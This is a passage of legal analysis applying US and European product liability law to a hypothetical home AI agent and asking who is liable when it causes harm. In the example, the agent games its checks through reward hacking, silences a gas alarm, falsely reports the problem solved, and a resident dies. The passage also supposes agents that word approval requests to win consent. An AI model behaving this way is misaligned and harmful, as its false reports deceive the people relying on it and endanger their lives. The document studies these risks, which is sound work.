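In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth LLC* (2011), the justices of the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed about what "unavoidable" harm means in a 1986 statute on vaccine injuries. Congress passed it after lawsuits over the DTP vaccine had driven two of its three American makers out of the market and the third had estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales. People injured by vaccines are compensated from a fund, financed by a tax on each dose, without having to prove a defect. In return, makers are not liable for side effects that were "unavoidable even though the vaccine was properly prepared" and carried proper warnings.

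Hannah Bruesewitz began having seizures within 24 hours of a DTP vaccination in 1992, when she was six months old. The compensation court rejected her parents' claim, and they sued the manufacturer over the vaccine's design. Justice Scalia, writing for the majority, treated the design as given. He reasoned that any side effect would be avoidable if the maker could have sold a different vaccine without the harmful element, so the word "unavoidable" would have no meaning unless it referred to the particular vaccine the company made. Justice Sotomayor replied in dissent that removing the harmful element often leaves a vaccine that does not work. In her view, a side effect is unavoidable only if no feasible alternative design would have eliminated it "without compromising" the vaccine's cost and utility.

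These readings give opposite results for the home agent. If the court takes the agent's design as given, including its access to the gas detector, the poisoning was unavoidable once the company had built the agent as planned and given a proper warning. On Sotomayor's reading, the company must also show that no feasible design would have prevented the death at an acceptable cost. Scalia objected that nobody could say how much extra cost or lost effectiveness would be too much. The same difficulty would arise with an agent that asked for confirmation so often that people stopped using it, but a cut-off circuit for one boiler is a much easier case.

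A developer could not simply adopt the majority's reading. Scalia said the Court did not need to settle the finer points of comment k, on which lower courts had disagreed. He was interpreting a statute that gave injured people another source of compensation and left decisions about vaccine design to federal agencies.

### Section 6 and the prescribing doctor

The Institute's 1998 restatement dropped the idea of unavoidable danger for drugs. Under section 6(c), which Henderson and Twerski helped to draft, a drug's design is defective only if reasonable health-care providers who knew its risks and benefits "would not prescribe the drug or medical device for any class of patients". This test allows some design claims that *Brown* rules out, but only against drugs that nobody should take. Claimants cannot rely on a better drug that a company might have developed, because only drugs already on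 the market count as alternatives.

Suppose a drug helps 5 patients in 100 and would harm the other 95. Under section 6(c) its design is not defective, because doctors can give it to only those 5. By contrast, if only expert drivers can handle a car safely, courts weigh its risks and benefits across everyone who is likely to drive it, because dealers do not turn other drivers away. Henderson and Twerski justify the special rule for drugs by the doctor's role in matching each drug to the right patients. They do not trust doctors completely, however, and cite a study that found an average of 70 side effects on a drug label, more than a busy doctor can easily weigh.

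A rule like section 6(c) would greatly help the home-agent company. The company could argue that the agent is suitable for at least one class of customers, those with all-electric houses, where no boiler can leak carbon monoxide. A prescriber would recommend the agent for those houses and refuse it for a house with a gas boiler. In the example, though, the company sells it to anyone. Without a prescriber to decide who should get a product, this rule would protect almost any general-purpose AI model, since nearly every model has some harmless use.

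### The home agent under each condition

The company's best argument is that nobody can make the agent safe. A court could test this argument by comparing the agent with the oral polio vaccine, which the Kansas Supreme Court considered in *Johnson v. American Cyanamid* (1986). The vaccine's benefit and danger come from the same process. As Justice McFarland explained, the weakened virus has to multiply in the gut to produce lasting immunity, and very occasionally the virus that multiplies there is virulent.

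A developer can make a similar argument about training by trial and error, since nobody knows how to get all of the competence without any of the gaming. But the poisoning had a second cause, the agent's control of the detector, which adds little to the agent's usefulness. If the agent carries out 1,000 tasks a year for a household and 5 of them involve alarms, boilers or locks, a version barred from those 5 can still do 99.5% of its tasks. It will still game about 30 tasks a year, but mostly by falsely reporting things like having ordered dishwasher tablets. Some risk would remain, since the agent might cut power to the detector through a smart plug. But a narrower agent would keep most of the benefit and remove much of the danger, which was not true of the polio vaccine.

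The meaning of proper preparation is less clear for a model. A vaccine's licence specifies how the manufacturer must make it, so a departure from the licence is objective evidence of a manufacturing defect. The home agent has no licence. The company can say that it shipped exactly the model it had trained and tested, but a claimant could reply that proper preparation includes using published remedies for reward hacking.

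The warning must also reach the right person. For most prescription drugs, warning the doctor is enough. Sabraw required a direct warning in *Kearl* because the clinic gave the vaccine without close supervision by a prescribing doctor. The home agent's buyers have no such adviser. A failure rate in a technical report would probably not be enough. The sheet in *Kearl* explained the risk in plain words, listed people who should consult a doctor first, and described the alternative vaccine. A comparable notice for the home agent would tell buyers that it may silence a gas alarm and report that the problem is solved. If the company also sold a version without access to alarms, the notice would have to mention that version, which would undermine the claim that the danger was unavoidable.

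The company would probably also struggle to show that the agent's usefulness justifies the risk. The alternative to the rabies vaccine was certain death. Mosk contrasted drugs with products such as construction machinery, lawnmowers and perfume, which people use "to make work easier or to provide pleasure", and a home agent is in the second group. The agent's risk may also be far greater than the polio vaccine's. The warning in *Johnson* reported about 30 cases of paralysis in 147 million doses, or one in 4.9 million. Suppose a million households each ask the agent to deal with one gas alarm a year, one alarm in 100 is real, and the agent silences 3% of the real ones without fixing the cause. That would leave 300 households a year exposed to gas, or about one in 3,300. The company's 3% is an average across all tasks, so the rate for gas alarms could be much lower or higher, but the company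 would need to know it before claiming that the benefit outweighs the risk.

### The missing doctor, the missing regulator and the bystander

The drug cases also rely on safeguards that the home agent lacks. A doctor knows both the drug and the patient. A heating engineer who inspected each house before activating the agent could play a similar role, as could the technical staff of a hospital that bought it, but a page of click-through terms could not. Mosk also noted that the Food and Drug Administration controls how companies test, make and market drugs, including their warning labels, which gives patients more protection than buyers of other products have. In the example, no agency approved the home agent before it went on sale.

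Bystanders are a problem even in the vaccine cases. Emil Johnson, who never took the vaccine, caught polio after his infant daughter was vaccinated, and a jury awarded him $10 million, most of it in punitive damages. The Kansas court reversed the judgment, holding that the vaccine was unavoidably unsafe as a matter of law and that the manufacturer had done enough by warning the daughter's doctor that people in close contact might catch the disease. An Arizona case before Chief Judge Howard involved another father, who died after catching polio in the same way.

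*Johnson* therefore gives a developer some support, because the maker escaped liability even though the victim had never agreed to the risk. But the vaccine also benefited people who had not taken it, because the weakened virus usually spread from vaccinated children to those around them and made them immune, and mass vaccination had nearly eliminated the natural disease. A guest asleep in a house run by the agent gets little or nothing in return for the danger. The guest also can't choose between not using the product and using it in a way that reduces the danger, which is the choice the California Supreme Court has said a warning is meant to provide.

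Sabraw was uneasy about leaving the loss with people like Elizabeth Kearl. He thought there was "substantial merit" in having the government compensate the few people injured by vaccines, since everyone benefits from vaccination, but he left the decision to the legislature. Congress created the vaccine fund the following year.

### Extending the rule to AI

The case for extending comment k is strongest for a product like a hypothetical AI system that monitors intensive-care patients and detects infections hours before the staff would. It occasionally games its own checks and misses a case. Nobody can train this out, and every safer system misses more infections. Doctors who know its error rate review its output, and a regulator has approved it. If this system were withheld until researchers solved reward hacking, patients would die, which is Mosk's argument for releasing imperfect drugs.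 The comment's wording would not exclude the system, since it describes unavoidably unsafe products as "especially common" among drugs but does not limit the rule to drugs. Sabraw wrote his test for "a drug, vaccine, or any other product", and cited a decision that had applied the rule to a mechanical pacemaker. The developer would still be liable for negligence and poor warnings, so it would keep some incentive to take care.

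One argument against extending the rule applies even to the hospital system. Mosk measured a drug maker's knowledge at the time of distribution because the maker then gives up control of the drug. A developer that runs a model on its own servers keeps control and can retrain, restrict or switch off the model at any time before an accident. The state of knowledge also changes quickly, as Anthropic's successive Mythos models show. A risk that was unavoidable at release may be avoidable by the time someone is hurt, and judging the developer only by what was known at release would give it little reason to apply remedies found later.

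Some scholars reject the exemption more broadly, or see drugs as a reason to impose liability. Page, in *Generic Product Risks* (1983), argued for strict liability even for dangers inherent in a product. Sharkey, in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), proposes regulating AI much as the United States regulates drugs, with safety review before release and product liability afterwards. She notes that lawsuits uncover dangers that drug trials miss, and thinks liability is needed even more while AI still lacks pre-release rules. On this view, a developer that invokes the drug cases should expect the scrutiny that drug makers face as well as the protection they receive.

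## Asbestos and a swimming pool: selling a known danger that has no safer design

The reasoning in the drug cases depends on doctors and regulators to protect users from a dangerous product. American courts have also decided cases about ordinary products that nobody knew how to make safe and whose users had no such protection. These courts broadly agree that a maker who knows of the danger must warn of it, but they have disagreed about whether a warning is enough, or whether a jury may find a product too dangerous for its usefulness even though no safer version exists.

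### The insulation worker's right to choose

Clarence Borel installed industrial insulation containing asbestos, mostly in Texas, from 1936 to 1969. At the end of a day's work he blew dust out of his nostrils by the handful. He knew the dust was bad for him, but he and his colleagues believed it dissolved in the lungs. In 1969 doctors found that he had asbestosis, an irreversible lung disease, and a year later surgeons removed his right lung because of a related cancer. He died before his claim against the insulation makers came to trial, and his widow took it over.

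In *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeal court applying Texas law, upheld a jury verdict of $79,436 against makers of asbestos insulation. The makers argued that nobody could have foreseen the danger to insulation workers until about 1968, but doctors had generally accepted by the mid-1930s that asbestos dust caused disease. The makers relied on a 1945 survey that found only three cases of asbestosis among shipyard insulation workers. But 95% of the men examined had worked in the trade for less than ten years, and the disease usually takes ten to twenty-five years to appear. Researchers who examined 1,522 insulation workers around New York in the 1960s found signs of it in almost half.

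The Fifth Circuit held each manufacturer to "the knowledge and skill of an expert". A manufacturer must keep up with scientific research and test its own product as thoroughly as the danger warrants. It may not wait for others to report the danger. None of the insulation makers had ever tested how their products affected the workers who installed them.

Under this standard, the home-agent company could not plead ignorance of published research on reward hacking. The duty to test would probably cause it more trouble. An expert maker would have tested how the agent handled gas alarms, rather than relying only on an average across all tasks. It would also have checked that its tests resembled real use, because a test on easy cases can mislead, as the 1945 survey did. For example, GPT-5's low rate of cheating on short programming tasks was a poor guide to its behaviour on larger ones.

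Borel's side described asbestos insulation as unavoidably unsafe. The court agreed that comment k might cover commercial products other than drugs if they were useful enough, and that the benefits of insulation might justify selling it. But the seller would still have to warn users, because they are entitled to decide whether the benefit is worth the risk. A developer who wants to extend comment k beyond medicine can therefore cite *Borel*, although the insulation makers lost because they had given no warning.

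A low failure rate would not excuse silence either. The court drew on *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), in which a polio vaccine gave the disease to about one person in a million. The vaccine's maker considered that risk too small to mention, but the judges in *Davis* required a warning because a person facing possible death or major disability should have a real choice. The insulation makers also could not leave the warning to the contractors who bought their products, since a warning has to be reasonably likely to reach the person at risk. By the same reasoning, a company that sold home agents to a landlord would have to make sure its warning reached the tenants.

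Borel's complaint alleged that the makers were negligent in failing to take their products off the market once they learned that asbestos was dangerous, as well as in failing to warn. The court decided the appeal on the missing warnings, so it did not rule on whether the makers should have stopped selling.

### When the maker says nobody could have known

*Borel* limited the duty to warn to dangers that a maker could reasonably foresee. Nine years later, the New Jersey Supreme Court rejected that limit in *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp* (1982). The makers in six asbestos cases argued that until the 1960s doctors had thought the danger was confined to textile mills, where the dust was much thicker. The court assumed this was true and still refused to allow the defence. It reasoned that the makers' reasonableness mattered only in negligence claims, and that a product without a warning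 was unsafe whatever anyone knew at the time. It wanted to spread the cost of the injuries among those who made, sold and bought asbestos products rather than leave it with the injured workers. It also doubted that juries could work out what scientists might have discovered in a given year.

The part of *Beshada* most relevant to AI is the New Jersey Supreme Court's reasoning about safety research. The makers had treated the state of knowledge as outside their control. The court replied that it depends partly on how much an industry spends on safety research, and that makers should not escape liability because they had spent too little to discover a hazard. The same argument applies to removing a hazard. If AI companies spend heavily on making agents more capable and very little on stopping them from gaming checks, they are partly responsible for the lack of a solution. The argument is weaker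 against a company that has spent heavily on the problem and published its findings, since it cannot control what its rivals spend.

The New Jersey Supreme Court soon retreated from its decision in *Beshada*. In 1983 one of its members, Justice Clifford, called the decision's theory "exotic". A year later, in *Feldman*, the court held that drug makers had to warn only of dangers they knew about or should have known about from reasonably available knowledge.

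California rejected the *Beshada* approach for warning claims against makers of any product. Carl Anderson worked as an electrician at the Long Beach Naval Shipyard from 1941 to 1976, near men installing and removing asbestos insulation. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991), the California Supreme Court allowed the makers to present evidence that nobody knew, or could have known, of the risk when they sold their products. "How can one warn of something that is unknowable?" the court asked. It reasoned that without such a defence, anyone hurt by a product without a label would win automatically.

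The California rule is still stricter than negligence. A careful maker might decide not to warn because its own tests contradicted those of other scientists. That could defeat a negligence claim, but the California Supreme Court said it would not defeat strict liability if the scientific community already knew of the danger. So a developer whose own tests showed no gaming of alarms could not rely on those tests if outside researchers had established that such gaming occurs.

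Justice Mosk, who had written the *Brown* opinion on prescription drugs, dissented in part. He thought the difference between strict liability and negligence would often disappear in practice, and complained that the majority was extending *Brown* beyond drugs, which he had not intended. The majority accepted that the holding in *Brown* covered only drugs, but thought its reasoning applied more widely. An AI developer in California therefore gets one of the two protections *Brown* gave drug makers. It need not warn of unknowable risks, but it has no general exemption from design claims.

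Justice Broussard added that evidence about the state of knowledge may be irrelevant when a claimant relies only on what consumers expect. This would help the resident in the carbon-monoxide case.

*Anderson* is little help to the home-agent company. The company could argue only that nobody knew the agent would game a gas alarm in particular, and after *Borel* a court would ask why it had not tested for that.

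### A pool with a slippery floor

In 1971 Arthur Henry bought an above-ground swimming pool and put it up in his garden in New Jersey. It had four-foot walls, a vinyl floor and about three and a half feet of water. A decal on the outside read "DO NOT DIVE" in half-inch letters. Three years later Gary O'Brien, aged 23, arrived uninvited and dived in, either from a platform beside the pool or from the roof of an eight-foot garage. His hands slid apart on the vinyl and his head hit the bottom.

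O'Brien's expert testified that wet vinyl was more than twice as slippery as the rubber latex used in in-ground pools, but he knew of no above-ground pool with a floor made of anything else. O'Brien argued that makers should not use vinyl in above-ground pools even if no other material was available. The maker's expert replied that a slippery floor was safer, because a diver's outstretched arms would glide along it and keep the head from striking the bottom.

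In *O'Brien v. Muskin Corp*, the trial judge let the jury consider only the pool's warning. The jury put 15% of the fault on the maker and 85% on O'Brien, so under New Jersey law he recovered nothing. In 1983, a majority of the New Jersey Supreme Court ordered a new trial. Justice Pollock wrote that the jury should have been allowed to decide whether the pool's risks outweighed its usefulness, "even if there are no alternative methods of making bottoms for above-ground pools".

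Pollock treated the lack of a safer design as one of several factors. A jury could also consider how useful the product was, how likely and serious the injuries were, whether a safer substitute would meet the same need, whether users knew of the danger and could avoid it, and whether the maker could spread the losses through its prices or insurance. A maker might win on some facts by showing that it had done everything technically possible, but "a product may embody the state-of-the-art and still fail" this test. The New Jersey Supreme Court distinguished products that fill a critical need from luxuries. If no one can make a luxury reasonably safe, the maker may have to pay for the injuries and may stop selling the product because of the cost.

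On this reasoning, the hospital system that detects infections would be much easier to defend than the home agent, even if both had the same unsolved tendency to game checks. Their developers would have the same evidence about the limits of alignment research, but the hospital system meets a far more serious need.

*O'Brien* is weaker authority than its language suggests. The court did not find the pool defective. It also had evidence that a safer floor was possible. The maker's customer service manager had testified that the pattern pressed into the vinyl could have been deeper, which might have made it less slippery. The court could have ordered a new trial on that ground without addressing products that have no safer design.

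Justice Schreiber, dissenting on this point, said the majority had turned strict liability into absolute liability. He argued that a defect means something is wrong with the product, and that a design is defective only if a safer one was available. He also objected to asking a jury to judge a whole type of product, because its verdict would set no precedent. One jury could condemn a home agent that the next jury approved, and the developer would not know whether it could keep selling the agent. The majority answered that under Schreiber's rule a maker with no safer design could protect itself just by attaching a warning, however many people the product killed.

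Yet Schreiber accepted that a few products are too dangerous to sell without paying for the harm they do. His example was a toy gun that fires hard rubber pellets. A court could reasonably decide that its maker should compensate an injured child, whatever the warning on the box. He thought judges should make such decisions, as a matter of policy.

### The return of the alternative-design requirement

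The New Jersey legislature narrowed the *O'Brien* rule in 1987. *Exemptions from liability* (New Jersey Revised Statutes, 2020) gives makers a defence if no feasible alternative design existed when the product left their control. In a model jury instruction, the New Jersey Courts call this "an absolute defense" that ends the case.

The judge must refuse this defence if there is clear and convincing evidence that (1) the product is egregiously unsafe or ultra-hazardous, (2) it carries risks that ordinary users cannot be expected to know about, or threatens serious injury to other people, and (3) it has little or no usefulness. A guest poisoned by the home agent could easily meet the second condition but would almost certainly fail on the third, since the agent is very useful.

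A separate paragraph protects a maker when the harm came from "an unavoidably unsafe aspect of the product" and the maker gave an adequate warning. It isn't limited to drugs or subject to the exception for useless and very dangerous products. This would help an AI developer more than anything in *Borel* or *Anderson*. The parties would dispute which aspect of the agent caused the harm. The company would point to the agent's tendency to game checks, which nobody can remove, while the claimant would point to its control of the gas detector, which the company could have removed in an afternoon.

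The timing rule could hurt a developer that runs a model on its own servers. If a court held that the home agent had never left the company's control, the company would have to answer for not using a feasible remedy that existed by the day of the poisoning.

The 1998 restatement takes a similar approach. According to a comment reproduced in InDret's *Defectiveness distinguished from dangerousness*, a claimant usually has to show a reasonable alternative design, even when the complaint is that this type of product should never have been sold. The comment names above-ground swimming pools, alcohol and firearms, and explains that courts have generally left decisions about widely used but dangerous products to legislatures and government agencies.

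The restatement also makes an exception for designs that may be "so manifestly unreasonable", because they have low social utility and are very dangerous, that the maker should be liable even if the claimant cannot show a safer design. *Categorical Liability for Manifestly Unreasonable Designs* (Toke, 1996) traces the wording to a proposal by a lawyer who represented injured people. The American Law Institute adopted the proposal in 1994, after critics attacked the alternative-design requirement as too favourable to business.

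Toke wanted the exception removed. He argued that courts are poorly equipped to decide whether society should have a product, that judges would override the choices of informed adults, and that the exception could eventually displace the rule. By his count, American courts had accepted liability for a whole category of products only three times, and legislatures had overridden all three decisions. Supporters of such liability replied that some consumers cannot properly judge extreme risks, and that making companies pay would drive the most dangerous products off the market or at least spread the cost among buyers. The first reply is somewhat persuasive for AI, because a buyer cannot inspect an agent for a tendency that its own developer can only estimate. But given Toke's count, a claimant would probably be unwise to rely on the exception alone.

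Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) describes a New Jersey claim that a federal court dismissed because the complaint neither identified a reasonable alternative design nor compared the product's risks with its usefulness. Someone injured by an AI agent would have to say in the complaint what design the developer should have sold instead.

### What could count as a safer AI agent

An older model is an obvious candidate for the alternative design, and the claimant could easily prove it feasible if the company had already sold it. But under the New Jersey Courts' *Charge 5.40D-1*, an alternative that would have prevented the injury is still not reasonable unless it makes the product safer overall. Older models often fail that requirement. Mythos 5 probably would if a claimant proposed it as the alternative to Mythos 5.2, which is much better behaved.

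A substitute can also create new dangers. In *Lewis v. American Cyanamid Company* (1998), a man injured by an insecticide fogger said the makers should have used a different propellant. A defence expert testified that the substitute could cause birth defects and was too highly pressurised to use safely. The trial judge set aside a $275,000 award because the man had not proved the substitute was practical. The New Jersey Supreme Court has since said that juries should settle genuine disputes about whether an alternative is feasible, so a company could not end a case merely by producing an expert who preferred the newer model.

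Suppose that, in every 100 tasks, an older agent completes 80, admits failing at 19 and games 1, while a newer one completes 95, admits failing at 2 and games 3. Most people would choose the newer agent to order groceries. The older one may be better for a gas alarm, because a resident who is told of a failure knows that the alarm still needs attention. The company could use the older model for alarms and the newer one for everything else, which would be a more persuasive alternative than using the older model for everything.

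An alternative design with fewer permissions would usually be easier to defend. *Beshada* gives the example of a car without seat belts, which is still worth having but is not reasonably safe, because belts reduce the danger without making the car less useful. Similarly, barring the home agent from detectors, boilers and locks would preserve nearly all of its usefulness.

The company's best reply comes from the New Jersey Appellate Division's *Berkoski v. Honda Motor Company, Ltd* (2025). In 2018 a Honda drifted across the centre line and hit an oncoming car, killing both drivers. The car that drifted had no lane-keeping software, which Honda fitted to the most expensive version of the model and could have added to the others for an extra charge. The other driver's widower argued that the car was defective without it. The court disagreed, holding that a maker need not install every available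 safety device in an otherwise safe car. It did not want to make every buyer pay for the software.

A developer could argue from *Berkoski* that selling a more restricted agent to cautious customers does not make its standard agent defective. But the New Jersey Appellate Division relied heavily on the common knowledge that a car needs steering, and few people know that an agent might silence a gas alarm and report the problem solved. Honda had also left out a device that might have corrected a driver's mistake, whereas the home-agent company had given its product a power that created the danger, and removing that power would not have made the agent more expensive.

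Human approval of risky actions is harder to assess, because the claimant must show that it would have prevented the injury. The resident had already asked the agent to clear the warning, and might well have approved a message that said only "Silence the alarm?" To prevent the injury, the message would have had to say that the detector was still measuring gas and the boiler was still running. The company should not let the agent write that message, since an agent that games checks might also word its requests to win approval. Simple software connected directly to the detector could write it instead. Based on the earlier figures, the resident would see about five such messages a year, too few to make the agent useless.

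The claimant might also argue that the company should not have sold the agent. Selling nothing is not an alternative design under the restatement, so the claimant would need the exception for manifestly unreasonable designs. A general-purpose home agent is probably too useful to fall within it. The reason for letting legislatures decide whether to ban a type of product is somewhat weaker for a new kind of agent than for swimming pools, because the comment refers to products already widely used. Still, a court might hesitate to condemn a whole class of software because of one death.

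Whether a safer design exists depends largely on how the court defines the product. It could treat a toy gun that fires foam as a safer version of Schreiber's pellet gun or as a different toy. Similarly, the company could argue that an agent without control of gas alarms is a different product, and that no safer version of its own agent exists. But it would then have to defend control of gas alarms, which adds much danger and little benefit, as an essential feature. That would bring its product closer to the kind that *O'Brien* and the exception describe.

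## Infected blood: the European defence when the risk was known

American courts usually ask whether a safer design was available, but the European development-risks defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect. A developer that knows its model games checks but cannot stop it therefore has trouble meeting the wording of the defence, even before a court weighs any evidence. The leading English decision, *A and others v National Blood Authority and another* (Queen's Bench Division, 2001), concerned donated blood. Doctors knew the blood might carry hepatitis, but for much of the period they had no test to screen it.

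### A defence for unknown dangers

European governments began work on a common product liability law in 1969 and 1970 because of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects when pregnant women took it. Injured people often could not prove that a manufacturer had been negligent. In 1985 the member states agreed Directive 85/374/EEC, which removed the need for this proof. Under Article 6, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect, taking all circumstances into account". Article 7(e) exempts a producer who proves that, when the product went on the market, "the state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not "enable the existence of the defect to be discovered". Article 7(e) does not mention the ability to remove a defect.

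The European Commission first proposed to make producers liable even for defects that nobody could have known about. According to the Queen's Bench Division, an advisory committee warned in 1979 that insurance against unforeseeable risks would be expensive and could discourage innovation. The Commission objected that excluding those risks would leave consumers to bear them. The directive eventually included the defence but let each state omit it from its own law, as Luxembourg and Finland did. The compromise is slightly odd, because the maker of another drug like thalidomide could try to use the defence by arguing that nobody had known how to detect the danger.

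Business groups also asked for a protection closer to what an AI developer would want. In 1980 the American Chamber of Commerce in Belgium proposed special wording for "unavoidably unsafe but useful products", modelled on comment k. The directive contains no such wording, so a developer who wanted that protection in Europe would be asking judges to supply a rule that legislators were offered but did not adopt.

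### Whose knowledge counts

Britain implemented the directive in the Consumer Protection Act 1987 but changed the wording of the defence. Its test is whether a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered the defect". The Commission took Britain to court, arguing that this wording turned strict liability into negligence, since a producer might escape liability by taking the usual precautions of its trade. The European Court of Justice ruled against the Commission in *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), because the Commission could not point to any British judgment that had read the Act that way and the Act required judges to follow the directive.

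More importantly, the European Court of Justice explained in its ruling what Article 7(e) requires. A producer must prove that even the most advanced knowledge of the time, in any industry, could not have revealed the defect. What the producer actually knew and what its competitors normally did are irrelevant. The court's one concession was that the knowledge must have been accessible. As an example of inaccessible knowledge, Advocate General Tesauro, who advised the judges, described a researcher in Manchuria whose findings appeared only in a local Chinese-language journal. He also thought that one expert's isolated warning was enough to make a risk foreseeable.

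Much of the research on reward hacking is published in English and free to read, so it is clearly accessible. A small firm that built a home agent on another company's model could not defend itself by saying that it employed no alignment researchers. It is less clear whether unpublished research counts as accessible. Mr Justice Burton, who decided the blood case, suggested that research kept inside a company's own laboratory might be a better example of inaccessible knowledge than the Manchurian one. An AI company could then argue that a rival's secret findings were inaccessible, but it could hardly say the same of its own.

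### The 114 claimants

Doctors had known since the 1940s that transfusions could transmit hepatitis. By 1975 they had recognised that something other than the hepatitis A and B viruses was causing infections, and British specialists thought 1% to 3% of donated blood carried it. Scientists at the American company Chiron announced in May 1988 that they had identified the virus, which became known as hepatitis C. Details of a screening test followed in April 1989. Japan introduced the test that December, but England and Wales did not begin routine screening until 1 September 1991.

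The 1987 Act took effect on 1 March 1988, and the 114 claimants had caught hepatitis C from blood or blood products they received on or after that date. Most had been having surgery, and others had just given birth or needed treatment for a blood disorder. One caught the virus at seven, from a transfusion after a road accident, and later cleared it. Another caught it at 45 during routine surgery, developed cirrhosis and needed a liver transplant. The claimants argued only that the blood was defective, not that the blood services had been negligent, so almost the only question at trial was whether a producer must pay for a danger it knew about and could not remove.

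The National Blood Authority, which had taken over responsibility for the English transfusion centres, argued that the blood was not defective. It said people were entitled to expect only that the service would take every precaution they could legitimately expect, not that it would do the impossible. Even if the blood was defective, the Authority argued, Article 7(e) gave it a defence, because nobody could have found the virus in a particular bag. It added that it had no choice about supplying blood, because hospitals depended on the supply and it had a duty to provide it. The home-agent company could not make this last argument, because it was free to keep its agent off the market.

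### Why it did not matter that the risk was unavoidable

Burton found that the public expected clean blood and was entitled to expect it. Doctors knew about the risk but rarely told patients, and a few newspaper articles had not changed what the public generally understood. Burton thought a patient's expectation is about the safety of the blood, and that it makes no sense to restate it as an expectation that someone has done every feasible test. A risk that the public knows about and accepts, such as illness from alcohol, would have been different.

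He also ruled that courts should ignore avoidability when they decide whether a product is defective. A court cannot tell whether a risk was avoidable without investigating what the producer should have done, and the directive was meant to spare claimants that investigation. Burton had just heard some 20 days of evidence on that subject. He agreed with the claimants' barrister that such an investigation is, for practical purposes, an investigation of fault.

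His best argument came from the structure of the directive. Article 7(e) gives producers a narrow escape for unknown defects and makes them prove that they qualify. If unavoidability prevented a product from being defective under Article 6, producers would have a wider escape that also covered known dangers, and claimants would have to disprove it. Luxembourg and Finland, which deliberately abolished the narrower escape, would still have the wider one. This argument is persuasive against treating unavoidability as a complete answer, but less so as a reason to ignore it, because a court could give it some weight without letting it decide the case.

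Burton said that avoidability is irrelevant whether the consumer or the producer raises it, so a claimant who wants to argue that the maker could easily have prevented the harm must sue in negligence. Under this rule, the resident in the carbon-monoxide case would not have to answer the company's evidence about the limits of alignment research, but could not use the cheap boiler cut-off to prove a defect either. The agent's usefulness would also be irrelevant, except to help decide whether a fully informed public would and should accept the risk.

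A warning would protect the company less under the directive than under comment k. Burton thought public acceptance of infected blood would have required at least publicity, and probably express warnings. Even these might not have been enough, because Article 12 prevents producers from contracting out of liability. The directive's standard is also what the public at large may expect, so a guest who never saw the warning is in much the same position as the buyer.

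### A known defect in an unknown bag

The parties disagreed about what "the defect" means in Article 7(e). The Authority took it to mean the virus in the particular bag of blood, which no test could reveal until 1989. The claimants took it to mean the presence of the virus in some blood, which specialists had known about for years. Burton thought that the wording allowed either reading but that the purpose of the defence favoured the claimants. The drafters had wanted to protect producers from unknown risks, and the Authority's reading would also protect them from known ones. He held that a producer who continues to supply a product once the risk is known does so "at his own risk".

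The Authority found some support in Tesauro's opinion in the earlier case, where he wrote that a producer cannot rely on its industry's failure to take measures against a defect "if such measures are capable of being adopted". The Authority inferred that a producer might be excused when no such measures exist. This is very close to the argument that nobody knows how to fix a model. Burton consulted the Italian original and concluded that Tesauro meant "even if" measures were available. Tesauro was discussing industry custom, so the passage is weak support for either side. Burton found stronger support in another passage, where Tesauro wrote that producers must bear foreseeable risks and can protect themselves through prevention, research or insurance. Of these, insurance is possible even when the company cannot cure the defect.

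Knowing about a risk does not require understanding its cause. The claims covered blood supplied from 1 March 1988, more than two months before Chiron announced its discovery, and the Queen's Bench Division still treated the danger as known. An AI developer could not rely on Article 7(e) if researchers know that training produces a model that games checks, even if they cannot explain why.

Burton said that a defect that appears in only some units "may qualify once" for the defence, before anyone has learned of the problem. An AI company might qualify if its model caused harm through behaviour that no published research had anticipated. The home-agent company would have to argue that silencing a gas detector was a new defect, distinct from the gaming it had already measured. That would be difficult, because the company already knew that the agent gamed other checks.

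In case a higher court disagreed with him, Burton also decided what the blood services could have done. Before a test for the virus existed, laboratories could check donors for a raised liver enzyme or signs of past hepatitis B, either of which suggested a higher chance of infection. These surrogate tests missed some infected blood and rejected some clean blood. According to a summary published by the Infected Blood Inquiry, Burton concluded that Britain should have introduced surrogate testing by March 1988 and routine screening for hepatitis C earlier than it did. The Authority's argument that the danger was unavoidable would therefore have failed on the facts, because an imperfect precaution would have reduced it. An AI developer that didn't use monitors because they catch only some cheating could expect a similar finding.

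However, the ruling on Article 7(e) affected who could recover damages. Burton found that infection in individual bags became discoverable on 1 March 1990. On the Authority's reading of the defence, anyone who received infected blood in the two years before that date would have recovered nothing.

Mondaq's *Hepatitis C Judgment* (2001) put the total compensation at more than £6 million, an average of over £50,000 per claimant. The government did not appeal, so the judgment remained the decision of a single trial judge. According to Hansard's *HL Deb 23 April 2001 vol 625 c24WA* (2001), ministers said they did not want to subject the claimants to further uncertainty, although an appeal could have clarified the future liability of health service bodies.

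### Bottles, blood and oysters in other courts

Germany's Federal Court of Justice had reached a similar result on 9 May 1995. A mineral-water bottle with a hairline crack had exploded and injured someone. The bottling plant used the latest technology and inspected its bottles in seven different ways, but had not found the crack. The court held that consumers expect a bottle to be free of even microscopic damage that could make it explode, and that this expectation does not change because the damage is technically impossible to detect. It also rejected the development-risks defence, because people had long known that reusable bottles of fizzy drinks could burst.

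Some lawyers took the German ruling to mean that the defence never covers manufacturing defects. Burton preferred a narrower explanation, that the defence failed because the danger was already known. Under the first reading, an AI developer could try to bring reward hacking within the defence by calling it a design defect. Under Burton's, that label would make no difference, because the defence depends on whether the danger was known. He also quoted a German handbook by Count von Westphalen, who wrote that in extreme cases a producer "must stop producing the insufficiently safe product".

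A Dutch court accepted the defence on facts much like those in the English case. In *Scholten v Sanquin* (1999), a patient had caught HIV from blood that passed screening because the donor had been infected too recently for the test to detect the virus. The blood foundation estimated the risk at one in a million. The County Court of Amsterdam held that the blood was defective, since the public was entitled to expect blood free of HIV and did not generally know about the remaining risk. But it held the foundation not liable, because a more sensitive test was not yet practical for screening.

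*Scholten* is the best European authority for a developer who says that nothing more was technically possible. It has limited weight because a court of first instance decided it, and Burton could not tell whether anyone had argued that a known risk falls outside the defence. He also criticised the Dutch court for asking what could be expected of the foundation, when expectations are relevant only to whether the product is defective. The foundation was also in a better position than the home-agent company, because it had screened its blood with the test then in use and had reduced the risk to far below 3%.

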